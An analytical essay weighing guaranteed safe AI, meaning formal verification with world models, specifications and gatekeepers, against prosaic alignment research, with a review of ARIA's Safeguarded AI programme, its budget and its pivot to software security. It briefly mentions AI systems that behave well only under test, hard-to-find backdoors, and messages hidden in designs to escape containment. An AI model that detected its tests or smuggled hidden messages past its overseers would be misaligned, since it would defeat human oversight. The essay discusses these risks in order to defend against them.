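# Guaranteed safe AI or prosaic alignment research: where should safety funding go?

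## What guaranteed safe AI proposes and what it competes with

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of research proposals for giving AI systems a quantitative safety guarantee, meaning a proof or mathematical bound showing that the chance of a stated harm stays below a stated limit. Its largest funder is the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), whose £59m Safeguarded AI programme aims to develop safety standards. Critics think the money would reduce risk more if it funded experimental work on the kinds of AI model that companies already build.

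Researchers call that experimental work prosaic alignment research. The name comes from the assumption, described in AISafety.info's *What is prosaic alignment?*, that artificial general intelligence will come from scaling up existing techniques, without fundamentally new ideas about how intelligence works. If so, today's models are reasonable stand-ins for future ones, and researchers can test safety methods on them now.

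The work has three main branches, all briefly covered in the annual Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety. Interpretability researchers look inside a network to learn what it represents and why it acts as it does. The review's entry *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) covers probes, which read a concept off the network's internal activity, and steering, which changes that activity, both for practical ends such as detecting hidden goals. Evaluations test whether a model has a given capability or propensity, though *Evals* (2025) describes the default method as "low-n sampling of a vast latent space". Researchers working on safety training study which kinds of training produce good behaviour that carries over to new situations. *Inoculation prompting* (2025) covers a current technique in which developers ask for mild misbehaviour during training, which aims to stop small misdeeds from leading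 to general bad behaviour.

### The case against relying on tests

Most of this work ends in some kind of test. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), the founding statement of the rival approach, argues that testing alone cannot give the confidence that society demands of aircraft or nuclear plants. The position paper has 17 authors, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. David Dalrymple, known as davidad, directed ARIA's programme at the time.

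They argue that testing can show that a model has a problem, but gives much weaker evidence that it has none. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. An attacker could also plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to find without the trigger. In *Safeguarded AI*, the ARIA programme's original thesis, Dalrymple (2024) adds that evaluators check a finite list of prompts, while users can build programs that call a model repeatedly, in far more combinations than anyone can list.

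For example, suppose an AI system has designed a controller that decides each minute how much power each generator on a grid supplies, and the grid operator will accept it only if the yearly chance of a major blackout is below 1 in 10,000. If each year counts as one independent test and the true yearly chance of a blackout is p, the chance of seeing n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. (This arithmetic is standard statistics, not the paper's.) The 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n years without a blackout is therefore about 3/n, so getting that limit down to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such years.

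The same rule makes one of the paper's own examples more precise. Dalrymple and colleagues write that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. The "probably" matters, because a car whose true failure rate was one per million miles would pass that test about 37% of the time.

No grid has 30,000 years of history, so the tests would have to run in simulation, and the result would hold only if deployment resembled the tests. Dalrymple and colleagues give several reasons why deployment might differ. People adapt, as when drivers become more aggressive around self-driving cars. Adversaries search for untested inputs. A sufficiently capable system might also recognise tests and behave well only during them, in which case more tests of the same sort would not help.

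Testing is still useful, and Dalrymple and colleagues object only to making it the whole safety case. They describe ways to get stronger bounds from experiments, including adversarial testing, randomised simulations and interpretability, and they want a portfolio that includes cheap evaluations as well as proofs.

### World model, safety specification and verifier

Proponents of guaranteed safe AI would add three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world. The safety specification states precisely which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier checks whether the system meets the specification according to the world model.

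For the grid, the world model would contain line capacities, generator limits, how the network responds when a power station trips, the odds of storms and the pattern of demand. It takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a *set* of probability distributions over what happens next, because some uncertainties have known odds (how often transformers of a certain age fail) and others do not (how factories will respond to a new tariff). Where the odds are unknown, the model lists the possibilities, and the system has to pass verification under every one of them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour this way, since they doubt that anyone can model people both accurately and legibly.

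The specification assigns each pairing of controller and world model a number between 0 and 1. Here it could be the highest probability the world model allows of a million customers losing power for over an hour during the year. The controller passes if that number is below 0.0001. So the method does not require a failure rate of zero, as Agustin Martinez Suñe pointed out to a critic who had read it as requiring one.

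A sample specification in Dalrymple's thesis uses the same threshold but counts only people whom the AI controller harms and who would have come to no harm had it done nothing. A similar refinement would matter for a grid, because a bad enough storm causes a blackout under any controller and an absolute limit might therefore be impossible to meet. A comparative limit would count only the blackouts the controller adds. The natural comparison would be with the existing control system, since a grid with no control at all fails quickly.

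The verifier cannot run through every possible year, but it can check a proof certificate, which is a record of a proof that a small trusted program can check without trusting whoever produced it. One kind, the barrier certificate, is roughly a function B that assigns a non-negative number to every state of the grid at every moment of the year. B must be at least 1 in any blackout state and below 0.0001 at the start of the year. With the controller running, the expected value of B a moment later must be no higher than its current value, from any state and under every distribution in the world model. A non-negative quantity that never rises on average has less than a 0.0001 chance of climbing from below 0.0001 to 1, so the chance of a blackout is below the limit.

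Finding such a function may take a huge search, but checking it takes much less computation, and it does not matter who or what found it. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis she wrote in May 2026 as the programme's new director, Nora Ammann accepts that a closed-form proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be intractable. She proposes instead to train a second network to serve as the certificate, and to keep the checker small.

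Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each part by how much safety each option would give if it worked. The ranking does not account for how hard the options are to build, and its numbers are not comparable across columns.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
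| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | Natural language, which a black-box AI interprets | Standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited, tractable properties | Test templates with randomised content |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they soundly abstract from physical laws | Formal logic, with neural networks standing in for some human concepts | Automated search for failures, from outside the system |
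| 5 | None; the specification covers all possible worlds | AI-written parts, all of which humans have audited | The same search, using the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would cover every input, given unlimited time |
| 7 | | Everything humans might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, plus a known limit on what a finite run has missed |
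| 9 | | | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

The paper argues that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. The grid controller would need a level 9 verifier but only a level 3 specification, because "blackout" is easy to define, unlike "harmful advice". Its world model would be close to level 4 for the wires and weaker for the customers, a mix the paper allows.

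Machine learning already produces good simulators, which makes the lower levels of the world-model column attractive. But Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not make a learned world model safe to plan with, because errors anywhere in the loop can feed into unsafe decisions. For example, a power grid model could be right on almost every ordinary day but wrong about a critical ice storm. Some researchers hope to learn models that are both accurate and open to formal analysis. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for this and cites partial results, but presents the overall approach as a vision.

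### What the guarantee covers

Any resulting guarantee holds only if the world model is right, in which case the chance of violating the specification is below the limit. It does not cover harms that the specification omits, so a controller could meet the blackout target while doubling everyone's bills or wearing out the transformers.

Dalrymple and colleagues also calculate how errors in the world model weaken the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a policy that provably meets the specification in the model will meet it in reality over n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For the grid, a year has 8,760 hourly steps, so ε has to be below about 1 in 88 million to keep the shortfall from model error under 1 in 10,000. By the 3/n rule, establishing that from hourly predictions would take some 263 million hours without an error, which is again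 30,000 years.

So the proof moves the testing problem to the world model, where confidence has to come from something other than a track record on this one grid. In a July 2026 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, Dalrymple argued that it comes from science, because good scientific theories are simple and physicists have tested them at scales far beyond anything that affects infrastructure. That seems right for the physics of power lines, but less obviously right for electricity demand, maintenance crews or saboteurs.

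### What a gatekeeper would check

A gatekeeper is a system that lets an AI's output or action through only if it passes verification. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) gives balancing electricity grids as one example, and Dalrymple's thesis describes the checks in enough detail to follow them.

Before deployment, copies of a frontier AI model help grid engineers write the world model and the specification, and people audit every change. Another copy searches for a proof that the proposed controller meets the specification. A formally verified proof checker then accepts or rejects the proof. If the search finds a case where the controller fails, that case can be added to the controller's training.

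The gatekeeper can also work while the controller is running. Before each action, such as opening a switch on a major line, it checks whether a simpler backup controller could still very likely bring the grid back to a safe state afterwards. If so, the action goes ahead. If the check fails or runs out of time, the backup takes over, and the previous check has already established that it can recover from the current state. Because each check covers the next step, the safety of the whole system can be proved by induction without proving anything about the main controller. The backup has to be safe but need not be efficient. A grid needs one because operators can't simply switch the grid off when something looks wrong.

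Dalrymple and colleagues propose a monitor that looks for signs that the world model no longer matches reality and switches to the backup when it finds them. They also suggest approving a system for a limited period, so that the proof has to cover less time.

### Proving a model safe and proving its outputs safe

In the guaranteed safe AI framework, the guarantee can apply either to an AI system, such as a large language model, or to what it produces. Safeguarded AI takes the second approach. Dalrymple told The Cognitive Revolution that the aim is to take AI that is not safe and treat it "kind of like uranium", inside an engineered containment vessel. The AI works in a sealed environment and produces an artifact, such as a piece of software or a small neural network with a single job, along with a proof that the artifact meets its specification. The artifact is released only if the proof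 is valid.

In the grid example, the *controller* can be proved safe even if the *designer* remains opaque. The proof needs a specification for only one device, with known sensors, known switches and a definable way of failing. Proving the designer safe would be much harder, because the specification would have to cover everything a general-purpose model might do in response to any input.

The workflow in Dalrymple's 2024 thesis ended by fine-tuning, pruning or distilling a frontier model into a controller that the proof search could handle, so a neural network of some size still needed a proof. Dalrymple and colleagues mention another route, which is to extract a readable policy from a network with interpretability tools and then prove properties of that policy. They suspect that extracting the policy may be harder than writing a world model, much as the rules of chess are simpler than a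 strong player's strategy, but they call this an empirical question.

Containment is still necessary because the proof covers the artifact and does not make its designer any more trustworthy. The container has to hold, and nothing unproved may leave with the artifact. Dalrymple worries, for instance, about messages hidden in an engineering design. He proposes a specification so tight that only one answer satisfies it. For a protective mask, it would set a required cost, weight and efficiency, followed by perhaps 50 ranked tie-breakers. He guesses that tasks of this sort generate 5% to 12% of GDP, but did not explain how he arrived at the figure.

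Much of what people use AI for, including conversation, falls outside that range, and there the behaviour of the model itself is what matters. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that guarantees may still apply to some modules of such a system, which leaves people less to control by hand. But verifying a power-grid controller would not show that anyone can prove a chatbot safe, and a plan to release only verified controllers should not be rejected because it is hard to prove things about very large networks.

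## Whether proofs can cover real-world harm

Dalrymple and colleagues want proofs to be one part of a portfolio. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) makes the stronger claim that proof is the only approach that can guarantee human control of artificial general intelligence.

Their argument assumes an adversary more intelligent than the people defending against it. Such an adversary will probably find any flaw that exists, so a system that seems safe only because nobody has found its flaw will not stay safe for long. Ordinary evidence of safety is little help, because the adversary can manufacture evidence or manipulate the people who weigh it. But an AI cannot prove a mathematical falsehood, however intelligent it is. The proof checker can also be very small. One for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, takes about 300 lines of Python.

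Tegmark and Omohundro would rebuild critical infrastructure around such proofs, starting with nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories. Chips would run only code that comes with a proof that it meets its specification. Because they think neural networks are too messy to verify, AI tools would generally translate the useful algorithms that networks discover into ordinary programs. In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a toy case in which he and Ziming Liu trained a network to add binary numbers, automatically extracted a Python program from it, and proved that the program adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training data. Addition is unusually easy to specify, though. Critics concentrated on another example from Tegmark and Omohundro's paper, in which terrorists order the DNA for a deadly virus. The paper proposes that DNA synthesis machines "would not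 operate without a proof of safety".

### The appeal to Gödel

The word "only" in Tegmark and Omohundro's claim depends partly on Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in every structure that satisfies a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Computers have finitely many states, so they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it.

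If a fully described computer with finite memory can never reach a forbidden state, a proof of that exists. Showing this doesn't require Gödel, because checking every state would settle the matter. But one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, a number with 2,467 digits, so a proof can exist without anyone being able to find it or write it down.

Outside the computer, the inference can fail in both directions. Suppose the axioms for a power grid leave out how hot transformers get. Then "no transformer will catch fire" has no proof, even if the real transformers are safe, because the axioms also fit an imaginary grid where one does catch fire. Now suppose the axioms wrongly state that every transformer shuts off before it overheats. Then the claim has a proof, but a real transformer can still catch fire. Gödel's theorem is about what follows from given axioms, and it doesn't help us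 find axioms that are true of the grid. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a related point from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, that a safety proof based on current physics might stop being relevant when physicists next revise their theories.

### Can anyone write the axioms?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (August 2024), Andrew Dickson argued that proofs cannot cover most serious AI threats. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules, and human behaviour is even harder to describe this way. Even with the rules, nobody could measure the starting conditions well enough to use them. Dickson thinks that predicting precisely how a new virus affects people would require simulating all of a body's roughly 36 trillion cells over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time.

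He also pointed to the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars. Engineers used formal verification to show that the lander's software had no internal bugs, but proved nothing about the physical landing. By one analysis, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so perfect software would leave most of the risk.

Omohundro replied in the comments that the fundamental laws are known, since the Standard Model and general relativity account for everything in ordinary experience. Another commenter objected that nobody can calculate everyday phenomena from those laws. Engineers use separate approximations for friction, fluids and semiconductors, and rely on measurements to connect them. For verification, the objection matters more than Omohundro's reply, because a proof needs equations that someone can calculate with.

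Nora Ammann of ARIA gave a better answer in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. The claims in a world model must all be true, but they need not be exact. For example, a guarantee that assumes only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees holds at any temperature below 50. For viruses, she suggested checking every viral protein against every protein on the surface of human cells. If no pairing lets the virus into a cell, it can't infect anyone. Ammann accepted that this is beyond current capabilities and would also rule out some useful gene therapies. The test is also narrower than the one Dickson had in mind, because a DNA sequence can encode a toxin that does harm without infecting anyone.

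Omohundro's answer on DNA was narrower still. He wrote that he and Tegmark had never proposed a system that works out which sequences are safe. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the proof would show that the machine can make only those. This target is much more believable, but it is hard to reconcile with the 2023 paper, in which AI systems would produce only biochemical designs that were "provably safe for humans". Under the new proposal, the board would judge sequences harmless without a proof.

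Omohundro argued that engineers already build reliable bridges from explicit rules, so an AI could supply a proof that its design follows them. A critic replied that the rules work because the people following them want the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted it to collapse could search for a design that satisfies every rule and still falls down. I think this is a serious objection, since the case for proof assumed an adversary from the start. Omohundro agreed that current engineering practice would probably not withstand powerful adversaries. He argued for proofs against every attack available to a specified class of adversaries, though someone would still have to define that class.

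Dickson also asked how a buyer would know that their machine is the one the proof describes. Ammann proposed cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. That seems workable for chips, but people would also have to trust the hardware.

### Has the difficulty only moved?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, likes formal methods and maintains a widely used tool for testing Python programs. Speaking for himself in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argued that the framework only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model is accurate enough. He would rather researchers spent their time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem.

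He also objected that even a small language model has billions of parameters, far too many for verification tools to handle usefully. And he argued that building verified tools instead of general AI would not remove the danger, because someone will turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action to take next and carrying out the answer.

Ammann largely agreed about the parameters, and said that guaranteed safe AI does not try to verify large models. She answered the main objection by saying that every safety strategy depends on assumptions about the world, and that guaranteed safe AI at least makes them explicit so that others can audit them.

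Direct threat modelling and formal world modelling overlap more than this debate suggests. A threat model for a grid would list storms, equipment failures and sabotage, and a world model needs the same list. Writing the list in mathematics makes it possible to check every combination of the listed threats, but takes much more work. Neither method covers a threat that nobody thought of. Direct threat modelling therefore seems better where the threats are hard to describe precisely, and formal modelling where they are well understood but interact in complicated ways.

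Hatfield-Dodds was not persuaded. He complained in the comments that advocates discuss closed, well-understood domains when asked whether the approach is feasible, but advanced AI in general when asked why it matters. He also called it "risible" to claim that anyone can produce approximations that are both sound and non-vacuous. For example, a grid model that allows any demand at any moment is sound, but no controller could pass verification under it. Engineers would have to exclude some patterns of demand before a controller could pass, and any pattern they excluded might still occur.

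Another critic asked how anyone would write a sound approximation of human psychology. Ammann had already conceded much of this point in her post. She recommended the approach for electrical grids, supply chains and similar control problems, thought it less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do, and did not consider it promising for chatbots. She argued that the approach is important because many narrow applications could add up to wide coverage, and because securing infrastructure would limit what a rogue AI could do. Her argument is reasonable, but it falls well short of showing that the approach is "the only path".

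### The chance that the model is wrong

How much a doubtful world model weakens a guarantee is a matter of arithmetic. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked it out for any argument that a catastrophe is unlikely. Applied to a verified system, their formula is:

P(harm) = P(harm | model right) × P(model right) + P(harm | model wrong) × P(model wrong)

The proof limits only the chance of harm if the model is right. The chance of harm if the model is wrong could be as high as 1, so the total chance of harm is at most the proved limit plus the chance that the model is wrong. The figures below are hypothetical.

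| Proved limit | Chance that the model is wrong | Most that the chance of harm could be |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 2.01% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2% | 2.0001% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 1.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.02% |

If there is a 2% chance that the model is wrong, making the proof a hundred times stricter barely changes the total risk, while halving that chance halves the risk.

These are upper limits, and the true risk may be much lower. If a wrong model led to harm only one time in 100, the total in the first row would be about 0.03%, which is still three times the proved limit. Ord and colleagues give a more extreme example. A reported risk of one in a billion becomes about one in a million if there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. An intelligent adversary would raise the risk by looking for situations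 that the model gets wrong. So under Tegmark and Omohundro's assumptions, the chance of harm given a wrong model may be close to 1, and the figures in the table are the ones to use.

The proof can still be worth having. Suppose an unverified controller would cause harm 5% of the time even if the model were right. The upper limit on the chance of harm is then about 7% without a proof and about 2% with one. Where the model is nearly certain to be right, as it may be for a simple chip executing instructions, the limit proved within the model is close to the real-world limit.

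A runtime monitor would also help. If it caught nine in ten model failures early enough for a backup controller to take over safely, the 2% would fall to about 0.2%. Hatfield-Dodds argued that runtime monitoring would be pointless if people really believed they had a guarantee. That seems wrong to me, since the guarantee depends on assumptions and the monitor is there in case they fail. But the monitor needs to be independent, because one built on the same mistaken assumptions could easily miss the same failures.

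Ord and colleagues also distinguish three ways an argument can fail: the background theory may be inadequate, the model may not fit the case, or the calculations may contain a mistake. They consider one mistake per thousand simple calculations a reasonable guess. Machine-checked proof removes nearly all calculation mistakes, but it doesn't correct the theory or the model.

### What verification costs

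Until recently, a more practical objection was that proofs took too much expert labour. The best evidence on both the value of proofs and the labour they require comes from HACMS, a programme at the US defence research agency DARPA. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how HACMS researchers rebuilt the software of several vehicles, including a small quadcopter and a Boeing helicopter that can fly without a pilot.

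At the start, professional hackers had six weeks with each vehicle and its source code, and found serious vulnerabilities in all of them. They could take over the quadcopter in flight. The researchers then replaced much of the quadcopter's software and proved that the new version was free of memory errors and would ignore any message without valid credentials. The hackers spent another six weeks on it and could not break in.

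In a later, harder test, the mission computer ran seL4, a formally verified microkernel (the core of an operating system), which kept the flight-critical code separate from an unverified camera program. The hackers got full administrator access to the camera program's partition. They destroyed the camera program during a flight, but could not get out of the partition or affect the flying.

Six weeks of failed attacks is only a test, but the contrast with the first round makes the result persuasive. It also shows that a small verified component can contain a large untrusted one, as a gatekeeper must. But the guarantee was limited. The researchers assumed that the hardware worked correctly, excluded attackers with physical access, and could not stop anyone jamming the radio. Proofs about software also would not keep a helicopter safe in bad weather.

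Proving seL4 correct took much more work than writing it. The team spent about two person-years designing and writing roughly 10,000 lines of code, 11 proving it correct, and nine improving their tools. Fisher and colleagues concluded that developers should verify only the most important code and should write it with the proof in mind from the start.

AI has quickly become better at proving that code meets a formal specification. In September 2025, *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg et al.) tested whether off-the-shelf language models could take a formal specification and write code with a proof. They succeeded on 82% of tasks in the verification language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. On the simpler task of verification alone, success in Dafny had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. By July 2026, *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* had reported that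 general coding agents did better than specialised theorem-proving systems. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) produced over 1,200 machine-checked theorems about three existing codebases with almost no human labour, and found real bugs in a drone autopilot.

The closest comparison with seL4 is *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026), in which two MIT researchers used AI agents to verify the kernel of xv6, a small operating system with 6,657 lines of code. xv6 was not written with verification in mind. The project took 102 days, including building the framework, and the proof is about 1.6 million lines long. Even if both researchers worked on it every day, that is less than 0.6 person-years, compared with 11 for the seL4 proof.

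The comparison is rough. The xv6 theorem covers a lot of hardware detail, but it does not rule out data leaks between processes, as the seL4 team's proof does for their kernel. It does not guarantee that the system will ever produce any output either. People also did much of the design, in prompts that totalled about three times the length of the paper. Still, the labour required has fallen so much that I don't think it is now a good reason to dismiss verified software.

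Besides 11 bugs in xv6, Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in the official formal model of the RISC-V processor, which was part of their world model. That finding is less encouraging for the wider programme. A processor is about as well understood as any physical system, because people designed it to follow written rules. If a model of a processor can contain a mistake, a model of electricity customers surely can too.

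The software around a proof can fail too. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on kirancodes.me, a programmer tested a verified compression library with random inputs. According to the passage that jmason.ie (2026) quotes, 105 million runs turned up no memory errors in the verified code but two bugs outside the part that the proofs covered, including one in the software that runs Lean programs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that made Lean itself appear to accept a bogus proof. Lean's developers have fixed it, but an AI that can't prove a falsehood might still get a particular proof checker to accept one. Running several small, independently written checkers would reduce that risk.

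Making proofs easier to produce also answers only part of Dickson's objection that AI will help too late. He expected AI to help prove theorems but doubted it would help as much with models and specifications. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) explains that language models suit proof search because a checker rejects their bad attempts. No such checker can reject a bad model of electricity demand, which people can only compare with data, or a specification that leaves out something they care about. The same paper argues that reviewing and testing specifications now matters more than ever.

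Proofs that are easy to produce can help a little with world models, because engineers can verify a controller again under many alternative models, or whenever new data changes a model. They do not help with a possibility that is missing from all of the models. They also do not answer the objections about human behaviour or about whether a real machine matches the one in the proof.

These objections are weakest for software security, and ARIA later turned towards it. Ammann had argued that securing critical software would be valuable even if the approach never extended to physical systems. Hatfield-Dodds agreed that better software security would be great, but did not think it was really an AI safety agenda. Another commenter disagreed with him, because a carefully aligned model is not much protection if someone can steal a copy and use it for something else.

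## What the money was spent on and what it produced

ARIA began with a broader aim than securing software. It exists to fund research that is unlikely to happen without it, and in his 2024 thesis Dalrymple argued that research on quantitative safety guarantees qualified. He wrote that very little of it was being done, even compared with the rest of AI safety. The usual view was that the guarantees were impossible, or would take too long and be worth too little compared with using frontier models directly.

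The programme set out to disprove three common claims. Tooling researchers were to show that people can write a precise mathematical definition of real-world safety, machine-learning researchers that training AI systems to meet such specifications can be economically competitive, and applications teams that organisations will use the results. Dalrymple wanted the programme to end with a demonstration in at least one narrow field, such as grid balancing or clinical trials, where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds.

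### The hoped-for agreement

A successful demonstration was also supposed to change how powerful AI gets deployed. Dalrymple imagined a group of "players" deciding whether to commit, for years, to using superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. He did not say whether the players were governments or companies, but in her 2026 thesis Ammann described the goal as an international consensus.

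In Dalrymple's model, the players' choice depends on how long the commitment has to last and what share of unrestricted AI's profit they can earn in the meantime. He thought people expected about 30 years and 3%, in which case nobody wants to cooperate. If the commitment is shorter and the share larger, the players face a prisoner's dilemma, where all of them would gain from an agreement but each would gain more by breaking it. He hoped a successful programme would shift expectations further, to 13 years and 6%. The game would then be a stag hunt, where cooperating is the rational choice for any player who expects the others to cooperate.

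On this view, £59m could influence much larger decisions, because the programme only had to change what the players believed was feasible. But a stag hunt also has an equilibrium in which nobody cooperates, so even complete success would not have guaranteed an agreement. The players would also need to check on each other, which is partly why Dalrymple wanted the tools to be open source. Rivals could then verify proofs about one another's AI systems.

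### The budget

ARIA stated a budget in each call for proposals. Dalrymple's three tooling calls offered £5.4m over two phases for theory, £14.2m for software, and £4.4m for sociotechnical research on questions such as who should set the acceptable level of risk. The machine learning budget was £1m to help teams prepare proposals and £18m for the winner. The applications call offered £5.4m for pilot projects and £8.4m for a second phase, though the same document elsewhere gives the second-phase budget as £8.2m.

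| Part of the programme | Planned budget | Budget after the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Tooling | £24.0m | £42.0m |
| Machine learning | £19.0m | £1.0m |
| Applications | £13.8m | £27.4m |
| **Total** | **£56.8m** | **£70.4m** |

In the last column, the £18m goes to tooling, as Ammann's thesis describes, and £22m for cybersecurity replaces the second phase of applications. The column adds up to £11.4m more than the £59m that ARIA still gives as the total. These are sums of published budgets, and ARIA may have spent less than planned on the early awards and may have used some of the £18m for cybersecurity.

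### Why ARIA cancelled the machine-learning award

The £18m was for a single UK non-profit, which would adapt frontier models to write world models, search for proofs and train controllers that a verifier could check. Dalrymple's 2025 call excluded for-profit companies, and universities could take part only through a separate non-profit. Because the same abilities could help people misuse AI, he wanted the organisation to have exceptional security and governance. Applicants had up to 10 pages to describe their technical plans and up to 40 to describe the organisation, and they had to find at least £3.6m from other funders.

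In one technical question, applicants had to predict how their results would improve over two years, given that AI in general would also improve. This was in effect a question about counterfactual value, meaning what a grant achieves beyond what would have happened without it. ARIA had warned in an earlier call that it might fund nobody.

Applications were due on 1 October 2025. Close to the deadline, Dalrymple told ARIA's chief technology officer that he would probably not select any of the applicants. The officer asked why they didn't stop immediately, and ARIA's chief executive soon agreed. Dalrymple recounted this in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025). He explained that every frontier model of the past year had exceeded his expectations, and that he now expected many of the abilities he had wanted to fund "to come online soon by default".

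He seems to have been right about proof search, since general coding agents had overtaken specialised theorem provers by the following summer. The evidence is thinner for the rest of the award, since an AI that is good at proving things about code may not be good at building a trustworthy model of a power grid. The award would also have created a secure organisation whose board had a duty to the public, and better commercial models do not replace such an organisation.

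### From power grids to software

ARIA had planned to use its applications budget to fund deployable products in two to four of the pilot fields by the end of 2027. In early 2026, it dropped that phase, although the existing pilots could finish and a few might get extensions.

ARIA's reason was that fast progress in AI had, in its view, disproved the hypothesis that developers might keep their most dangerous models off the open market. The applications were meant to demonstrate a much safer way of using powerful AI than a general-purpose chatbot, which would reduce risk most if those models stayed off the market. If anyone can use a dangerous model directly, having a grid operator use it through a gatekeeper doesn't help much.

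This is a good argument against treating the applications as a way to contain AI. But the dropped phase would have been the most direct test of the objections Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds raised, since the teams would have had to build world models accurate enough to rely on and precise enough to prove things about. Verified software avoids most of that difficulty. Ammann's thesis keeps energy, transport and medical devices as later targets, and she is considering another applications call in 2027, but the programme ends that December.

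Ammann, who became director when Dalrymple moved to an advisory role, published the new thesis in May 2026. She judged that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would aim to make society more resilient instead. In SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, she argued for starting with software. She said that AI that finds bugs helps attackers and defenders about equally, but defenders also have to get each fix installed, and many already have a backlog of patches. A proof can rule out a whole class of bugs at once, though she acknowledged that specifications for real systems remain hard to get right.

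ARIA estimates in its cybersecurity call that a robust solution would be worth at least a trillion pounds a year worldwide. That figure reflects the size of the problem, so it is weak evidence of what one programme can achieve. It also covers only the 30–40% of losses that ARIA attributes to attacks on the software itself, because proofs about code do not stop phishing or many supply-chain attacks.

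The new focus also reversed a 2024 decision to leave verified software out of the applications call. ARIA had excluded it because the AI community already considered it possible and valuable, and ARIA's job was to change what people consider possible or valuable. By 2026, there was more reason to fund it. The cybersecurity call cites 22 vulnerabilities that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of which Firefox's developer rated high-severity. But the call also mentions growing interest and investment in AI for formal verification, which makes it more likely that someone else would have paid for some of this work.

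ARIA originally offered £20m for three to six teams and a separate red team. It has since announced £22m for eight projects, which average £2.75m each and range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android phones. The call sets out eight-week cycles. Each team spends six weeks building and verifying a component, the red team attacks it for a week, and the original team then spends a week reviewing the results and choosing its next target.

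A project running from September 2026 to the end of November 2027 has time for about eight cycles. ARIA expects teams to budget up to £200,000 per cycle for computing, or £1.6m over the whole project. So a team of perhaps two to four people could spend more than half of an average grant on computing.

### What exists so far

Most of the visible results are early-stage research. ARIA lists 22 theory projects, more than the 10 to 16 awards it originally expected to make. Many of them use category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes how structures fit together, to combine different kinds of model. A power grid model, for example, needs continuous equations for the lines, discrete rules for the switches and probabilities for the weather. Two grantees, Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, wrote an April 2026 paper on proving that large systems are stable by combining proofs about their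 parts.

ARIA highlights an applications pilot led by the start-up HASH. Its team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built a library and mathematical models of supply-chain processes, and identified the most promising uses. This is useful groundwork and what the first phase was supposed to produce, but it is still a long way from a controller with a proven limit on the probability of harm.

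The main tooling product is due in 2027. Under the schedule from before the pivot, the theorists were to deliver a complete definition of the modelling, specification and proof languages in September 2026, and the programmers were to finish the software about a year later. ARIA describes the toolkit as still in development. Ammann plans for it to store models and proofs in a form that many AI agents can work on in parallel, and to help people review the specifications.

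The machine-learning organisation whose award was cancelled was supposed to take over maintenance of the software once the programmers had finished it. Ammann's thesis lists maintenance among the programme's open questions. If nobody maintains the software, much of the tooling money could be wasted, because Ammann expects the most important applications to come from other people after 2027.

### What the grants add when AI is improving

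The £18m award shows how faster AI progress can make a field more promising but a particular grant less useful. Suppose a funded team would take 24 months to build an AI system that is good at finding proofs. If commercial models would reach the same level after 36 months, the grant makes that ability available a year earlier. If they would reach it after 12 months, the grant adds nothing, even if the team does everything it promised.

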